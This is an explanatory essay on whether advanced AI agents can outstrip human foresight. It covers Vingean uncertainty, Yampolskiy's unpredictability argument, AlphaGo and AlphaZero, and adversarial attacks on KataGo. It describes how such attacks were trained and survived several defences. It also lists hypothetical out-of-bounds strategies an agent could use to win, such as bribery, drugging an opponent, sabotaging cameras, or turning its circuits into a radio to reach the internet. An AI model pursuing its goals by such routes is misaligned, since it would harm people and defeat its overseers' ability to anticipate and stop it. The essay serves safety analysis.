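# Can advanced AI agents exceed human foresight in the open world?

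## What does it mean to exceed human foresight?

Foresight is the ability to predict what will happen, or which actions would bring about a given outcome. For most of history, nothing on Earth had more foresight than people. In chess, the best programs now do. They beat every human player, sometimes with moves that no human would have predicted.

An agent is a system that chooses actions to bring about some outcome, and a chess program is a simple example. A strategy is a course of action, of one or more steps, aimed at an outcome. A chess program's strategies stay inside a bounded domain, where everyone knows the legal actions, rules and winning conditions and nobody can change them. Engineering, war, business, software and politics are open domains, where nobody can list all the possible actions or their effects. AI safety researchers want to know whether an advanced agent could exceed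 human foresight in open domains too, because the people who must approve or stop an agent's actions usually rely on anticipating what it might do. However, "exceeding foresight" can mean several different things.

### Sure of the result, unsure of the move

An amateur playing a strong chess engine can be nearly certain that the engine will win, but can only guess its next move, and will often guess wrong. Knowing more about the end than about the next step is strange, because people normally predict where a process ends by working through its steps.

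Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the risks of advanced AI, addresses this puzzle in the Read the Sequences essay *Belief in Intelligence*. Suppose the former world champion Garry Kasparov plays a lesser grandmaster, Mr. G. A weak player who tries to guess either man's next move can only look for the best move he can find himself, so he makes the same guess for both. Yudkowsky argues that the weak player's belief that Kasparov is better is a belief about how the game will end. The player gives more probability to the many final positions in which Kasparov has won, and a draw or a loss would count against his belief.

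Similarly, a passenger whose friend is driving to the airport through an unfamiliar city is confident of arriving without knowing any of the turns. The passenger doesn't need a map, or even to know where the trip started, but does need to know that the driver wants to make the flight, plans competently and knows the city.

Anyone can predict that a thermostat will keep a room near 20°C without knowing when the heating will come on. The timing depends on the weather and the number of people in the room, and it is hard to predict only because those conditions are. In chess, however, both players can see the whole board, and the weaker player still can't predict the stronger player's next move.

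Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, ran into that barrier when he wanted to write about the first human with amplified intelligence. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online encyclopedia that covered AI safety at length, opens with his account. He once submitted something along those lines, and the editor John Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can give a character a faster ship or a bigger army just by saying so, but has to think of a clever plan in order to write one for a cleverer character.

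*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) described science-fiction writers running into "an opaque wall across the future". Five years later, in an email debate among Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Vinge reduced his claim to a milder one, that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than earlier ones, which is well short of saying they would be unknowable.

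Yudkowsky gives a sharper version of the barrier, using Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov in a 1997 match. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play as well as it did by making the predicted moves. So to build a player better than themselves, its programmers had to give up the ability to intuit its moves. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states the general rule that in domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. The accompanying state of mind is called Vingean uncertainty, in which an observer becomes less sure of what an agent will do, but more sure that it will succeed, as the agent grows more capable.

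A person could in theory run Deep Blue by hand and get its exact move, as a reader of the entry on Vinge's principle rightly objected. But Deep Blue could look at billions of positions, as Finney and colleagues noted at the time, and at one position a second, a single billion would take nearly 32 years. The principle holds for predictors who work without machine aid and finish in the time the game allows. Arbital states the first condition, but the principle needs the second as well.

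### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Unpredictability doesn't require intelligence, since a random number generator is unpredictable too. A thought experiment on Arbital separates this kind of unpredictability from that of a strong chess player. At every turn, an observer assigns a probability to each of Deep Blue's legal moves. If there are 20 moves and the observer has no idea which is best, they can assign 5% to each. These probabilities are well calibrated, because exactly one of every 20 moves labelled 5% is played. A second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to the observer's probabilities. The observer's forecasts for the two players are therefore identical on every turn, yet the observer would expect to lose to Deep Blue and would have good hopes of beating RandomBlue.

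The contrast is clearer if the observer has some skill. Suppose that in a typical position the observer gives three sensible-looking moves a 25% chance each and splits the remaining 25% among the other 17. Over 40 moves, RandomBlue will play about ten of the poor-looking moves, and its chance of playing none is about 1 in 100,000. If the observer's probabilities are well calibrated, Deep Blue will also play about ten, but the two players will differ in how good those moves turn out to be.

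One of these moves is a queen sacrifice. The observer thinks a player who makes it would have a 10% chance of winning, compared with 60% for the obvious move, and gives a 2% chance that Deep Blue will choose it. That 2% is the observer's estimate of the chance that the sacrifice has some merit the observer has missed, which makes it better than every alternative. In Arbital's notation, the probability that Deep Blue plays $x$ is the probability that $EU[x] > EU[y]$ for every other move $y$, where $EU$ is the program's own estimate of how well a move will turn out.

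When Deep Blue plays the sacrifice, the observer learns that its search ranked the move highest and, if they trust the search, has to raise the estimate from 10% to something above 60%. When RandomBlue plays it, the observer learns nothing about the position. There is still a 98% chance that the move is as bad as it looks, and even if it isn't, RandomBlue will probably miss the follow-up. So the same move, with the same 2% probability beforehand, is bad news for the opponent when Deep Blue plays it but good news when RandomBlue does.

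The observer can make identical forecasts for every move and opposite forecasts for the game only because the observer's computing power is limited. The probability of a complete game is the product of the probabilities of its moves, and the probability of losing is the sum of the probabilities of all games that end in a loss. The move probabilities in every position therefore determine the odds of the result. But 20 options on each of 40 moves make about 10^52 sequences for one player alone, so no human does the sum. The observer instead forecasts the result from a belief about the player's goal and skill, and never reconciles that forecast with the move-by-move figures.

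*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) calls the kind of doubt involved logical uncertainty. A person has it when they know a computer's program and input but haven't done the calculation, for example to find whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd or even. If the input instead depends on an unseen coin toss, the uncertainty is of a different kind, and only looking at the coin will help. Standard probability theory doesn't allow for logical uncertainty. Under the theory, if one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first, so a perfect reasoner must be at least as sure of every true claim about the digits of pi as of 1+1=2.

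Doubt about Deep Blue's next move is mostly logical uncertainty, which comes from being unable to work out everything that follows from known facts. A reasoner can be uncertain about its own future choices in the same way. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that if a logically omniscient agent knows its later actions will be rational, it also knows which policy it will follow. A reasoner with less computing power can trust an agent's competence without knowing what the agent will do.

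### Three grades of surprise

In a *choice surprise*, the observer knows the agent's options but does not predict which one it will take. Deep Blue's opponents, for example, could have listed every legal chess move, but they failed to predict which one it would make.

An *option surprise* is a strategy that the observer had not thought of, but whose merit is clear once someone points it out. For example, a 10th-century householder wants a cooler home but can think only of shade and thick walls. When a neighbour suggests diverting the stream so that cold water runs through the living room, the householder immediately sees why it would work.

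A *mechanism surprise* is a strategy that the observer would not expect to work even after seeing the full design, because it depends on facts the observer lacks. An air conditioner is an example for a householder who doesn't know how pressure relates to temperature, or that electricity can turn a motor. Its compressor squeezes a gas, which makes the gas hot. The gas sheds that heat outdoors, expands, and comes back colder than the room. In a drawing of the machine, though, the householder would see a box with some coiled pipe in it and have no reason to prefer it to any other box of coiled pipe. Extra cleverness would not help much, because a householder who came up with the exact blueprint by accident would discard it.

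Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives matching terms for agents. A cognitively uncontainable agent may use strategies that people would not think of in advance. A strongly uncontainable agent may use strategies that people would not expect to work even after seeing them. Chess can produce option surprises as well as choice surprises if a strategy is a fifteen-move plan rather than a single move, because people may not have thought of the sequence even though each move in it is on the list of legal moves.

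Both terms are relative to a domain. No agent is uncontainable at tic-tac-toe, because a person who knows the basic strategies can draw against a perfect player, so greater intelligence gives no advantage. Arbital adds that this holds only if the agent has no actions beyond the board. An agent that could turn its own circuits into a radio, reach the internet and offer a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent would be acting in a larger domain than tic-tac-toe.

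The grades of surprise also differ in how they are overcome. More analysis of the position helps with a choice surprise, and hearing the idea is enough to remove an option surprise. A mechanism surprise lasts until the observer learns the missing facts, either from a teacher or by switching the machine on. So people can judge a plan they could not have devised much more easily if it contains only an option surprise.

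### Predicting the world and being hard to predict

Saying that a machine exceeds human foresight can mean that it predicts the world better than people do, or that people cannot predict what it will do. People often conflate these two claims, but neither implies the other.

RandomBlue is the extreme case of an agent that nobody can predict and that has no foresight. Less artificial cases are common. Arbital describes an agent in a rich domain (Yudkowsky's term for one too large and irregular for people to search) that searches a part of the possibilities that people find hard to handle. Its strategies will surprise people even if it is less competent than they are overall, and Arbital suggests interpreting most anecdotes about algorithms doing surprising things this way. Conversely, a sprinkler controller with a perfect weather forecast has better information about the weather than its owner,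 but in a desert where it never rains, the owner can predict perfectly that it will water the garden every evening.

*A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (2026) defines two quantities using entropy, the standard mathematical measure of uncertainty. Forward uncertainty, $H(S' \mid S, A)$, is how uncertain the outcome $S'$ remains when the agent's state $S$ and action $A$ are known. Backward uncertainty, $H(S, A \mid S')$, is how uncertain the state and action remain when the outcome is known. An agent with superior foresight has low forward uncertainty, meaning that its actions have the effects it chose them for. Forward uncertainty doesn't depend on how well onlookers can guess the action. The airport trip combines low forward uncertainty with high backward uncertainty, since the driver's turns lead reliably to the terminal, but someone who sees only the arrival can't tell which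 of the many routes the driver took.

An agent exceeds human foresight in a domain if it reaches its outcomes more reliably than people would, using strategies that people with the same information and reasonable time would not have proposed or would have immediately rejected. Neither a bizarre action that fails nor success by a well-known method, however fast, is evidence of this.

If a chess player with a long record of wins makes a queen sacrifice that looks terrible, an onlooker can reasonably infer that the player foresaw something the onlooker missed. Giving an untested agent the same credit assumes that it has superior foresight, which is what needs to be shown.

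### Yampolskiy's impossibility argument

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turns Vinge's principle into an impossibility result. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, calls an intelligent system unpredictable if people cannot "precisely and consistently" name the particular steps by which it will pursue its objectives, even when they know its final goals. The proof is short:

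1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. Then the person can make the same decisions.
3. That makes the person as smart as the superintelligence.
4. A superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

Yampolskiy repeats the proof in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), as part of a wider case about the limits of human control.

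The third step is the weak one, because people can predict and copy an agent's choices without having its skill. A passenger who asks the driver for the route can predict every turn to the airport, and could then drive it, without knowing how to find the way around the city. Similarly, someone who runs a second copy of Deep Blue can predict its moves without being able to find them alone. The proof therefore covers only people who predict without such help, which is the restriction Arbital had already put on Vinge's principle. It also requires a domain where humans can't play perfectly, since matching a superior agent at tic-tac-toe takes no special intelligence.

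The word "consistently" also limits the claim. The proof denies that a person could predict every decision correctly, but leaves open predicting most of them. A novice can predict that a champion will not walk into checkmate on the next move, and when a player has only one legal move, anyone can name it. Yampolskiy grants that better-than-random prediction is possible. And because the argument assumes a superintelligence, it can't show that any actual agent is better than people at business or war.

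The remaining result is fairly modest because it concerns only exact actions, and Yampolskiy's own survey of the literature lists much that people can still predict. Deep Blue's developers knew that it would try to win, even though they did not know what moves it would make. The physicist Michael Nielsen argues that people can use the laws of physics to rule out some futures, whatever intelligence is at work in them. Similarly, even an arbitrarily smart agent should not be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. The philosopher Nick Bostrom expects competing superintelligences to follow economic rationality in some respects. He adds that their builders may be able to influence their values, and that people could then predict a lot about the world that follows.

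Physical limits hold whatever the agent wants, but predictions of outcomes depend on knowing its goal. The passenger could be no more confident of reaching the airport than of the driver's intention to go there. Yampolskiy points out that in most real cases, people may know a system's overall goal only vaguely. Sometimes the means are easier to identify than the goal. In Arbital's example, people can tell that a giant alien machine's superconducting cables carry power efficiently, but not what the power is for.

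In a debate with colleagues, Hal Finney argued that useful prediction is possible even across a vast gap in intelligence. Insects understand nothing about human society, yet butterflies avoid large animals, which saves some of them from collectors, and cockroaches thrive around people. Their instincts contain a crude model of people that is adequate for the few things that matter to an insect. This is a good reply to the claim that a superior agent is simply unknowable. But natural selection shaped those instincts over many encounters, and they offer little protection against a poison that no earlier insect met.

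Yampolskiy's conclusion that unpredictability will "forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility" does not follow from the proof. Everybody knew that Deep Blue's next move would be legal, even though nobody could predict which move it would make. An impossibility result about safety itself requires a different argument. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) offers one from computability theory, which concerns all possible agents with general computing tools, regardless of their intelligence. When memory and running time are finite, whether an agent is safe becomes decidable but remains intractable.

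*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) analyses, for a simplified case, how much an observer can rule out about an agent's action without knowing exactly what it will be. The agent always takes the decision that its internal model of the world rates highest. The observer has watched the agent in one environment, where the agent's beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct, and wants to predict its decision in another. The agent is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out every decision but one, and weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one.

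Their running example is a medical system that chooses between two treatments. Among the patients it has data on, treatment 1 works for 60% and treatment 0 for 40%. A hospital then wants to use it on patients who also take a second drug, which keeps their blood pressure at a fixed, healthy level. Two world models fit everything the observer has seen. Under one, treatment 1 works for 80% of these patients and treatment 0 for 20%. Under the other, treatment 1 works for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%. The observer cannot tell which model the system has learned, so cannot rule out either treatment.

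The doubt in the example comes entirely from the change of setting, and the system need not be smarter than the observer. Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer who knows what changed can sometimes exclude some decisions, more easily if the new conditions were already common in the old environment. They also prove that watching the agent in several environments narrows the range further. If the observer knows only that something has changed, but not how, past behaviour doesn't let them exclude any decision. The same is true if the agent's real goal may be unrelated to the one the observer has been measuring.

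Weak predictability can be enough for safety if the observer can rule out the dangerous decision. A hospital does not need to know which treatment the system will pick if it knows that the system will not pick the fatal one. But the method deals with choice surprises, and it cannot rule out an option that nobody has thought of.

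## What have chess and Go programs shown?

Board games provide the best-documented cases of machines finding strategies that experts missed. Deep Blue evaluated positions using features that people had chosen, so its win in 1997 could be explained by human chess knowledge plus very fast calculation. Twenty years later, programs learned chess and Go without human examples. Researchers have since measured how unusual such programs' moves were and how much people learned from them. They have also found simple ways to beat some of these programs.

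### Learning by self-play

AlphaZero, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, plays chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it the rules of each game and no other knowledge. It combines a neural network, which is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable settings, with a procedure for looking ahead called Monte Carlo tree search. Training runs as follows:

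1. The network starts with random settings. For any position, it outputs a probability $p$ for each move and a number $v$, which estimates the final result on a scale from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win).
2. Before each move, the program simulates many continuations from the current position. The simulations favour moves that the network rates as probable, that have led to good positions so far, and that earlier simulations have rarely tried.
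3. The program chooses its move according to how often the simulations chose each option, a set of frequencies written $\pi$. It plays both sides this way until the game ends and the rules give the result $z$.
4. Training adjusts the network to bring $v$ closer to $z$ and $p$ closer to $\pi$.
5. The adjusted network plays the next games.

The adjustment in step 4 reduces a single quantity:

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^\top \log p + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

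The first term is the error in the predicted result. The second is large when the network gave low probability to moves the search preferred. The third discourages extreme values of the network's settings, $\theta$.

The loop works because searching ahead usually finds better moves than the network's first prediction. Training the network to predict the moves the search picks gives the next search a better starting point. The program can also discover good moves that the network first rates poorly, because random noise in the move probabilities sometimes leads the search to try them. If such a move keeps leading to good positions, the search returns to it more often, and the next version of the network rates it higher.

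After four hours of training, AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish, a champion chess program. The fully trained version played Stockfish 100 times, winning 28 games, drawing 72 and losing none. It examined 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million, so its advantage came largely from choosing which lines of play to examine. AlphaZero also independently discovered the 12 openings that human players use most, which suggests that people had already got a good deal right.

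The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero with being the first program to show that one method could be both general and strong. But the method was general only across games that share several convenient features. Exact rules let the program work out where any sequence of moves would lead without trying it on a real opponent. A clear winner gives it the number $z$ to learn from. Games are also easy to repeat, and AlphaZero's training took 700,000 steps with 4,096 positions in each, or about 2.9 billion positions. Finally, the search can return to the same position thousands of times to try different moves, which is rarely possible outside games.

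### Moves 37 and 78

Unlike AlphaZero, its predecessor AlphaGo first learned from thousands of games played by human experts and then began playing against itself, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*. It could therefore estimate how likely a human was to play a given move. In Seoul in March 2016, it won four of five games against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles.

Google reported after the match that AlphaGo had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play its move 37 in the second game. About 325 points on the board were empty, so someone choosing among them at random would have been some 30 times more likely to play there than a human expert was by AlphaGo's estimate. Experts' training steered them away from the move, so they were not merely unaware of it.

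Professional commentators first took AlphaGo's move 37 for a mistake. In *From games to biology and beyond* (2026), Demis Hassabis, who leads DeepMind, writes that about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win, and he calls this "incredible foresight". That may be too generous if he means that AlphaGo foresaw the position a hundred moves ahead. The program picks the move with the best estimated chance of winning, and a well-placed stone tends to become useful somewhere. The professional player An Younggil also thought that the lead changed several times after move 37.

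In the fourth game, AlphaGo failed to anticipate Lee's move 78, a wedge into the centre of the board. According to Google, this move also had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human. On the next move, AlphaGo still put its chance of winning at 70%. Its estimate fell sharply about eight moves later, and it then made a run of very bad moves and lost. The Go writer David Ormerod suspected that AlphaGo's search had discarded the crucial line too early. The professional Gu Li had not foreseen the move either.

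Both moves were choice surprises, because anyone could have listed every empty point on the board. Commentators doubted Move 37 even after seeing it, but it was not a mechanism surprise, because they weren't missing any facts about Go. They only had to see how the game continued.

Later programs widened the gap. In 2017 the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, lost 3–0 to a newer version of AlphaGo and concluded that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*, which quotes him, reports that this version soon lost 89–11 to AlphaGo Zero, which had learned without human games. Players' strength is usually given as an Elo rating, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts the score between them. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, no human Go player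 has exceeded 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. By the standard formula, a human rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against it.

### What people learned from the programs

If people can learn a program's strategies after seeing them, the strategies were beyond human foresight but within human understanding. Go has decades of game records, so researchers can check whether players learned strategies from programs.

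*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. The study used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to simulate 10,000 game patterns for each move, and compared the chance of winning after the human's move with the chance after the program's preferred move. The quality of human moves changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of other strong programs in 2016 and 2017.

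Shin and colleagues also looked for the first move in each game that created a sequence absent from all earlier games in their data. Players began to make these novel moves earlier. Before 2016, a novel move scored about 0.61 points lower on the quality index than a comparable familiar one. Afterwards, familiar moves improved by 0.60 points and novel ones by 1.11, so the difference shrank to about 0.09. On average, novel moves were still no better than familiar ones.

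Players seem to have done more than memorise the programs' moves. About 60% of human moves differed from KataGo's first choice, and those moves improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, even though 99% of games had left every known sequence by move 21. Players also replied better when an opponent had just departed from the program's preferred line.

This study uses KataGo to evaluate play, so "better" means better according to the kind of program the players were learning from. The timing alone also can't prove that the programs caused the change. The review *Computers and chess masters* describes stronger evidence from a natural experiment. Go players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to the new software, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did.

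Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried something more ambitious. They searched AlphaZero's network for chess ideas that were missing from human play, and then taught them to grandmasters. The network represents a position as a long list of numbers. The researchers compared these lists along the line of play that the search preferred, $a_t^{+}$, with those along a line it had rejected, $a_t^{-}$. A "concept" was the simplest direction $w$ (the one with the smallest total weight) for which

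$$w \cdot a_t^{+} \ge w \cdot a_t^{-}$$

at every step $t$. In other words, it was something that the preferred line consistently had more of. They kept a concept only if examples of it could teach an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero, and if AlphaZero's games accounted for it better than human games did.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, first solved puzzles based on these concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions, with no explanation in words, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Together they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterwards. Every player improved, by between 6 and 42 percentage points. Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2.

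One puzzle shows what kind of idea the players had missed. A grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the opening. AlphaZero reached the same square by a seemingly wasteful detour. It first moved the bishop further along the diagonal, inviting Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and have the better game, a sacrifice that would lose if the pawn had not moved.

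A strong player who sees the whole line can understand why it works, which makes it an option surprise. The grandmasters' improvement also suggests this, since examples alone seem to have been enough to teach them. However, the study had only four participants and no comparison group, so some of the gain may have come from learning to expect strange moves in general. The grandmasters still missed more than half of the new puzzles after the lesson, so recognising a good idea was evidently easier than producing one. The study also can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could never learn, because the researchers deliberately selected teachable concepts.

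### A simple way to beat KataGo

An ordinary player can beat a top Go program despite being rated more than a thousand points lower, as Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) showed in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They trained a program solely to beat one such program, KataGo. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could query the copy's network to predict how the copy would reply.

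The attacking program learned to get KataGo to form a large ring of stones, which it then surrounded and captured. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often fell only one move before the capture. With 4,096 simulations per move, KataGo is much stronger than any human, but it lost 97.3% of 1,000 games to the attacker. With 10 million simulations per move, which would take over an hour per move on a good home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

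Amateurs easily beat the attacker, even though it beats KataGo and KataGo beats them. A single rating scale can't describe such a circle, so the one-in-1,600 figure holds only for opponents who play in the usual way.

People can also use the strategy. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, studied the attacker's games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without computer help. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine free stones, a handicap that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the strategy against several other strong programs.

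In these ring positions, a human beginner with a little advice has better foresight than a program that outplays every professional in other positions. But people had been using KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had discovered the weakness. Finding it took a computer search that used about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's training, along with unlimited games against a copy that never changed.

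KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. This stopped the original attack, but Wang and colleagues retrained the attacker and brought its win rate back to 47% against a patched version running 4,096 simulations per move. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested three defences more thoroughly.

The first was further use of the developers' own remedy. A new attacker beat the strongest KataGo network of late 2023 in 91% of games at 512 simulations per move. It used a different trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and the rule against repeating positions stops it from recapturing. Another attacker, using a larger ring, beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games at 65,536 simulations.

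Next, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training a defender and training an attacker, for nine rounds. The final defender beat all the earlier attackers, but lost 42% of its games to the last attacker at 65,536 simulations. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% of its games against this defender at 512 simulations. It had learned another version of the ring attack. Humans find the variations similar and about equally easy to stop, but a defence against one did not work against the next.

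Finally, the researchers replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, but ring attacks beat that too. They now suspect that self-play itself causes the weakness, because a program whose only opponent is a copy of itself may never meet the odd strategies that would expose its mistakes. None of the three defences removed the weakness, but they did make successful attacks harder to find against a program that searches deeply. With much more training of this kind, such attacks might eventually become impractical.

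### How much material is skill worth?

All the games described so far, apart from Pelrine's with the free stones, began on equal terms. In handicap chess, the stronger side starts without some of its pieces, which tests how far skill can make up for missing resources.

Ordinary engines such as Stockfish give only a lower limit. Stockfish searches for the best move against an opponent who replies as well as it would, and a player who starts a knight down against such an opponent is probably lost whatever they do. It also has little or no training in games that start a knight down. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler notes that in handicap chess, playing the best move matters much less than keeping the position tense, even if that means giving up another pawn or two.

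Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's method, now has versions trained for handicap play. The project's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) shows how much this training matters. In March 2024, a standard Leela network, adjusted to play more ambitiously, lost clearly to the grandmaster David Navara after starting without a knight. That December, a network trained for handicap games won just as clearly against Awonder Liang, who had almost the same rating as Navara.

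Later opponents had either a larger advantage or more time. The forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* gives the result of a slow match in January 2025. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reports a fast match against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) covers slow games against strong club players and masters and compares them with fast games against grandmasters from the world's top 50.

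| Opponent | Leela starts without | Opponent's time per game | Leela's wins, draws, losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navara, 2024 | a knight | fast, various | 2, 2, 6 |
| Liang, 2024 | a knight | fast, various | 6, 7, 1 |
| Benjamin, 2025 | a knight | 60 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 1, 5, 2 |
| Nakamura, 2025 | a rook | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 7, 5, 2 |
| Top-50 grandmasters, 2025 | a rook | mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 39, 11, 9 |
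| Jerusalem players, 2025 | a rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 18, 8, 5 |

The Jerusalem players had an average rating of 2166, far below grandmaster level, but they could think for an hour and a half while Leela moved at blitz speed in up to 12 games at once. They mostly lost because Leela kept the position complicated until they overlooked something. Stockfish later graded every human winner's accuracy at 97% or higher, and some players lost with 90 to 92%.

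Leela has also played without its queen against opponents missing one knight. In Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who runs the programs, describes offering $300 to the first strong titled player to score more than half the points over 30 consecutive fast games. Leela took over 86% of the points in the first 300 games against strong players, most of them international masters. Kaufman then allowed an extra second per move. Several grandmasters still failed, and only Jeffery Xiong, an elite blitz player, succeeded, with a total score of 20–14. Leela often steered into blocked positions where its opponent could not easily make progress without giving material back, and beating it took more than 70 moves on average.

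Extra time helps the human player a lot. Starting without a rook, Leela performed like a player rated 2909 in the fast games against top grandmasters, but only 2321 in the slow games in Jerusalem. Leela can recover from a lost position only if its opponent makes mistakes, and people make fewer mistakes when they have time to check their moves. From these results, Leela Chess Zero's developers estimate that in a slow game, Leela without a rook would be an even match for an international master rated about 2400, and Leela without a knight for a strong grandmaster rated about 2600.

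## How does the open world differ from a game board?

Even when Leela's opponents were losing badly, they knew that its bishops would move diagonally and that captured pieces would stay off the board. The rules of chess exclude a vast number of events, even though they leave room for a vast number of surprising plans. People can rarely rule out so much outside games.

Yudkowsky's term "rich domain" captures this difference in two conditions. A domain is rich, relative to human intelligence, to the extent that:

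1. its strategies are too numerous and irregular for people to search through and find all the best ones, and
2. what people know about how it works does not let them easily prove that some event can't happen or that some goal can't be reached.

Both conditions come in degrees.

### From paper to a room with a board in it

Tic-tac-toe on paper meets neither condition. Each of the nine squares can be empty or hold a cross or a nought, which gives 3^9 = 19,683 arrangements, and only 5,478 of them can arise in a legal game. According to *255,168 ways of playing Tic Tac Toe*, the first player wins 131,184 of the possible games, the second player wins 77,904, and 46,080 are draws. A computer can check every game and show that two players who make no mistakes always draw.

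Chess has far too many lines of play for a machine to check them all. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated that a typical position has about 30 legal moves. One move by each side therefore gives about 1,000 possibilities, and 40 such pairs give 10^120 lines of play. Shannon reckoned that a machine checking one line per microsecond would need over 10^90 years to choose its first move, though the arithmetic gives about 10^106 years. Looking up the right move in a table would also be impractical, because the table would need about 10^43 positions.

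So chess meets the first condition, but it mostly fails the second. A bishop that starts on a light square will never attack a dark one, and a king and a single knight can never checkmate a lone king. A novice can't imagine everything a strong program might do on the board, but as Arbital points out, they do know it won't reach out and knock over the board.

That assurance disappears when two people play the same game across a table. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists ways to win a real game of chess. A player could pick a move especially likely to fool this opponent, or could annoy the opponent, bribe them with candy, drug them or shoot them. The player could also switch the pieces while the opponent looks away, pay the referees, or sabotage the cameras to make it look as if the opponent cheated.

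Only the first of these is a chess move. The others work through things that the rules of chess don't describe, such as the opponent's body, the referees' bank accounts and the cameras. Everything else in the room adds more options, alone and in combination. The last option on the list is to achieve whatever the win was meant to achieve "via some entirely different path". A player who wants the prize money, for example, could get it in any of the ways that people get money, and there are too many of those to list. This is why Yudkowsky's scale of richness puts a physical game of tic-tac-toe above Go as an abstract game, with the human brain, the internet and the real world higher still.

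Programs have accidentally won games because of computer limits that aren't part of the game's rules. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, describes a 1997 class competition at the University of Texas at Austin in which programs played five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. One program could request moves extremely far from all the others. Its opponents enlarged their stored copy of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match. In the mathematical game, a mark that far away wastes a turn, but it won here because the opponents had to store the board in a computer's limited memory.

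### Small worlds and large worlds

Decision theorists have a similar distinction, which comes from the statistician Leonard Savage. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, starts with an omelette. A cook has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth egg that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. Three acts and two possible states of the egg give six outcomes, from a six-egg omelette to no omelette and five ruined eggs. If the cook has a probability $P$ for each state $s$ and a value $U$ for each outcome, the best act $f$ is the one with the highest

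$$\sum_s P(s)\,U(f(s))$$

where $f(s)$ is the outcome of the act in that state.

Savage shows how to extend the table when it seems to leave something out. A cook who doesn't know whether one rotten egg spoils an omelette can divide each state by the answer, which makes four states instead of two. If a bad result would lead to another decision, the cook can include that decision in the act, as in "break into bowl, and in case of disaster have toast". But each addition makes the table bigger. Taken to its limit, the method requires a person to choose a single policy for the rest of their life, covering every contingency. Savage calls this "utterly ridiculous", and adds that people can't even plan a picnic or play chess that way. In practice they use a small world, a piece of the problem simple enough for such a table. Savage could give no general rule for choosing the piece.

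*Making decisions in large worlds* explains the distinction with two proverbs that Savage used. In a small world you can always look before you leap, while in a large world you can't cross some bridges until you come to them. The rules of chess determine what every line of play leads to, so chess is a large world for people only because they can't compute fast enough. Business and war would be large worlds even for someone with unlimited time, because nobody can list every outcome beforehand when some involve things that nobody has thought of yet.

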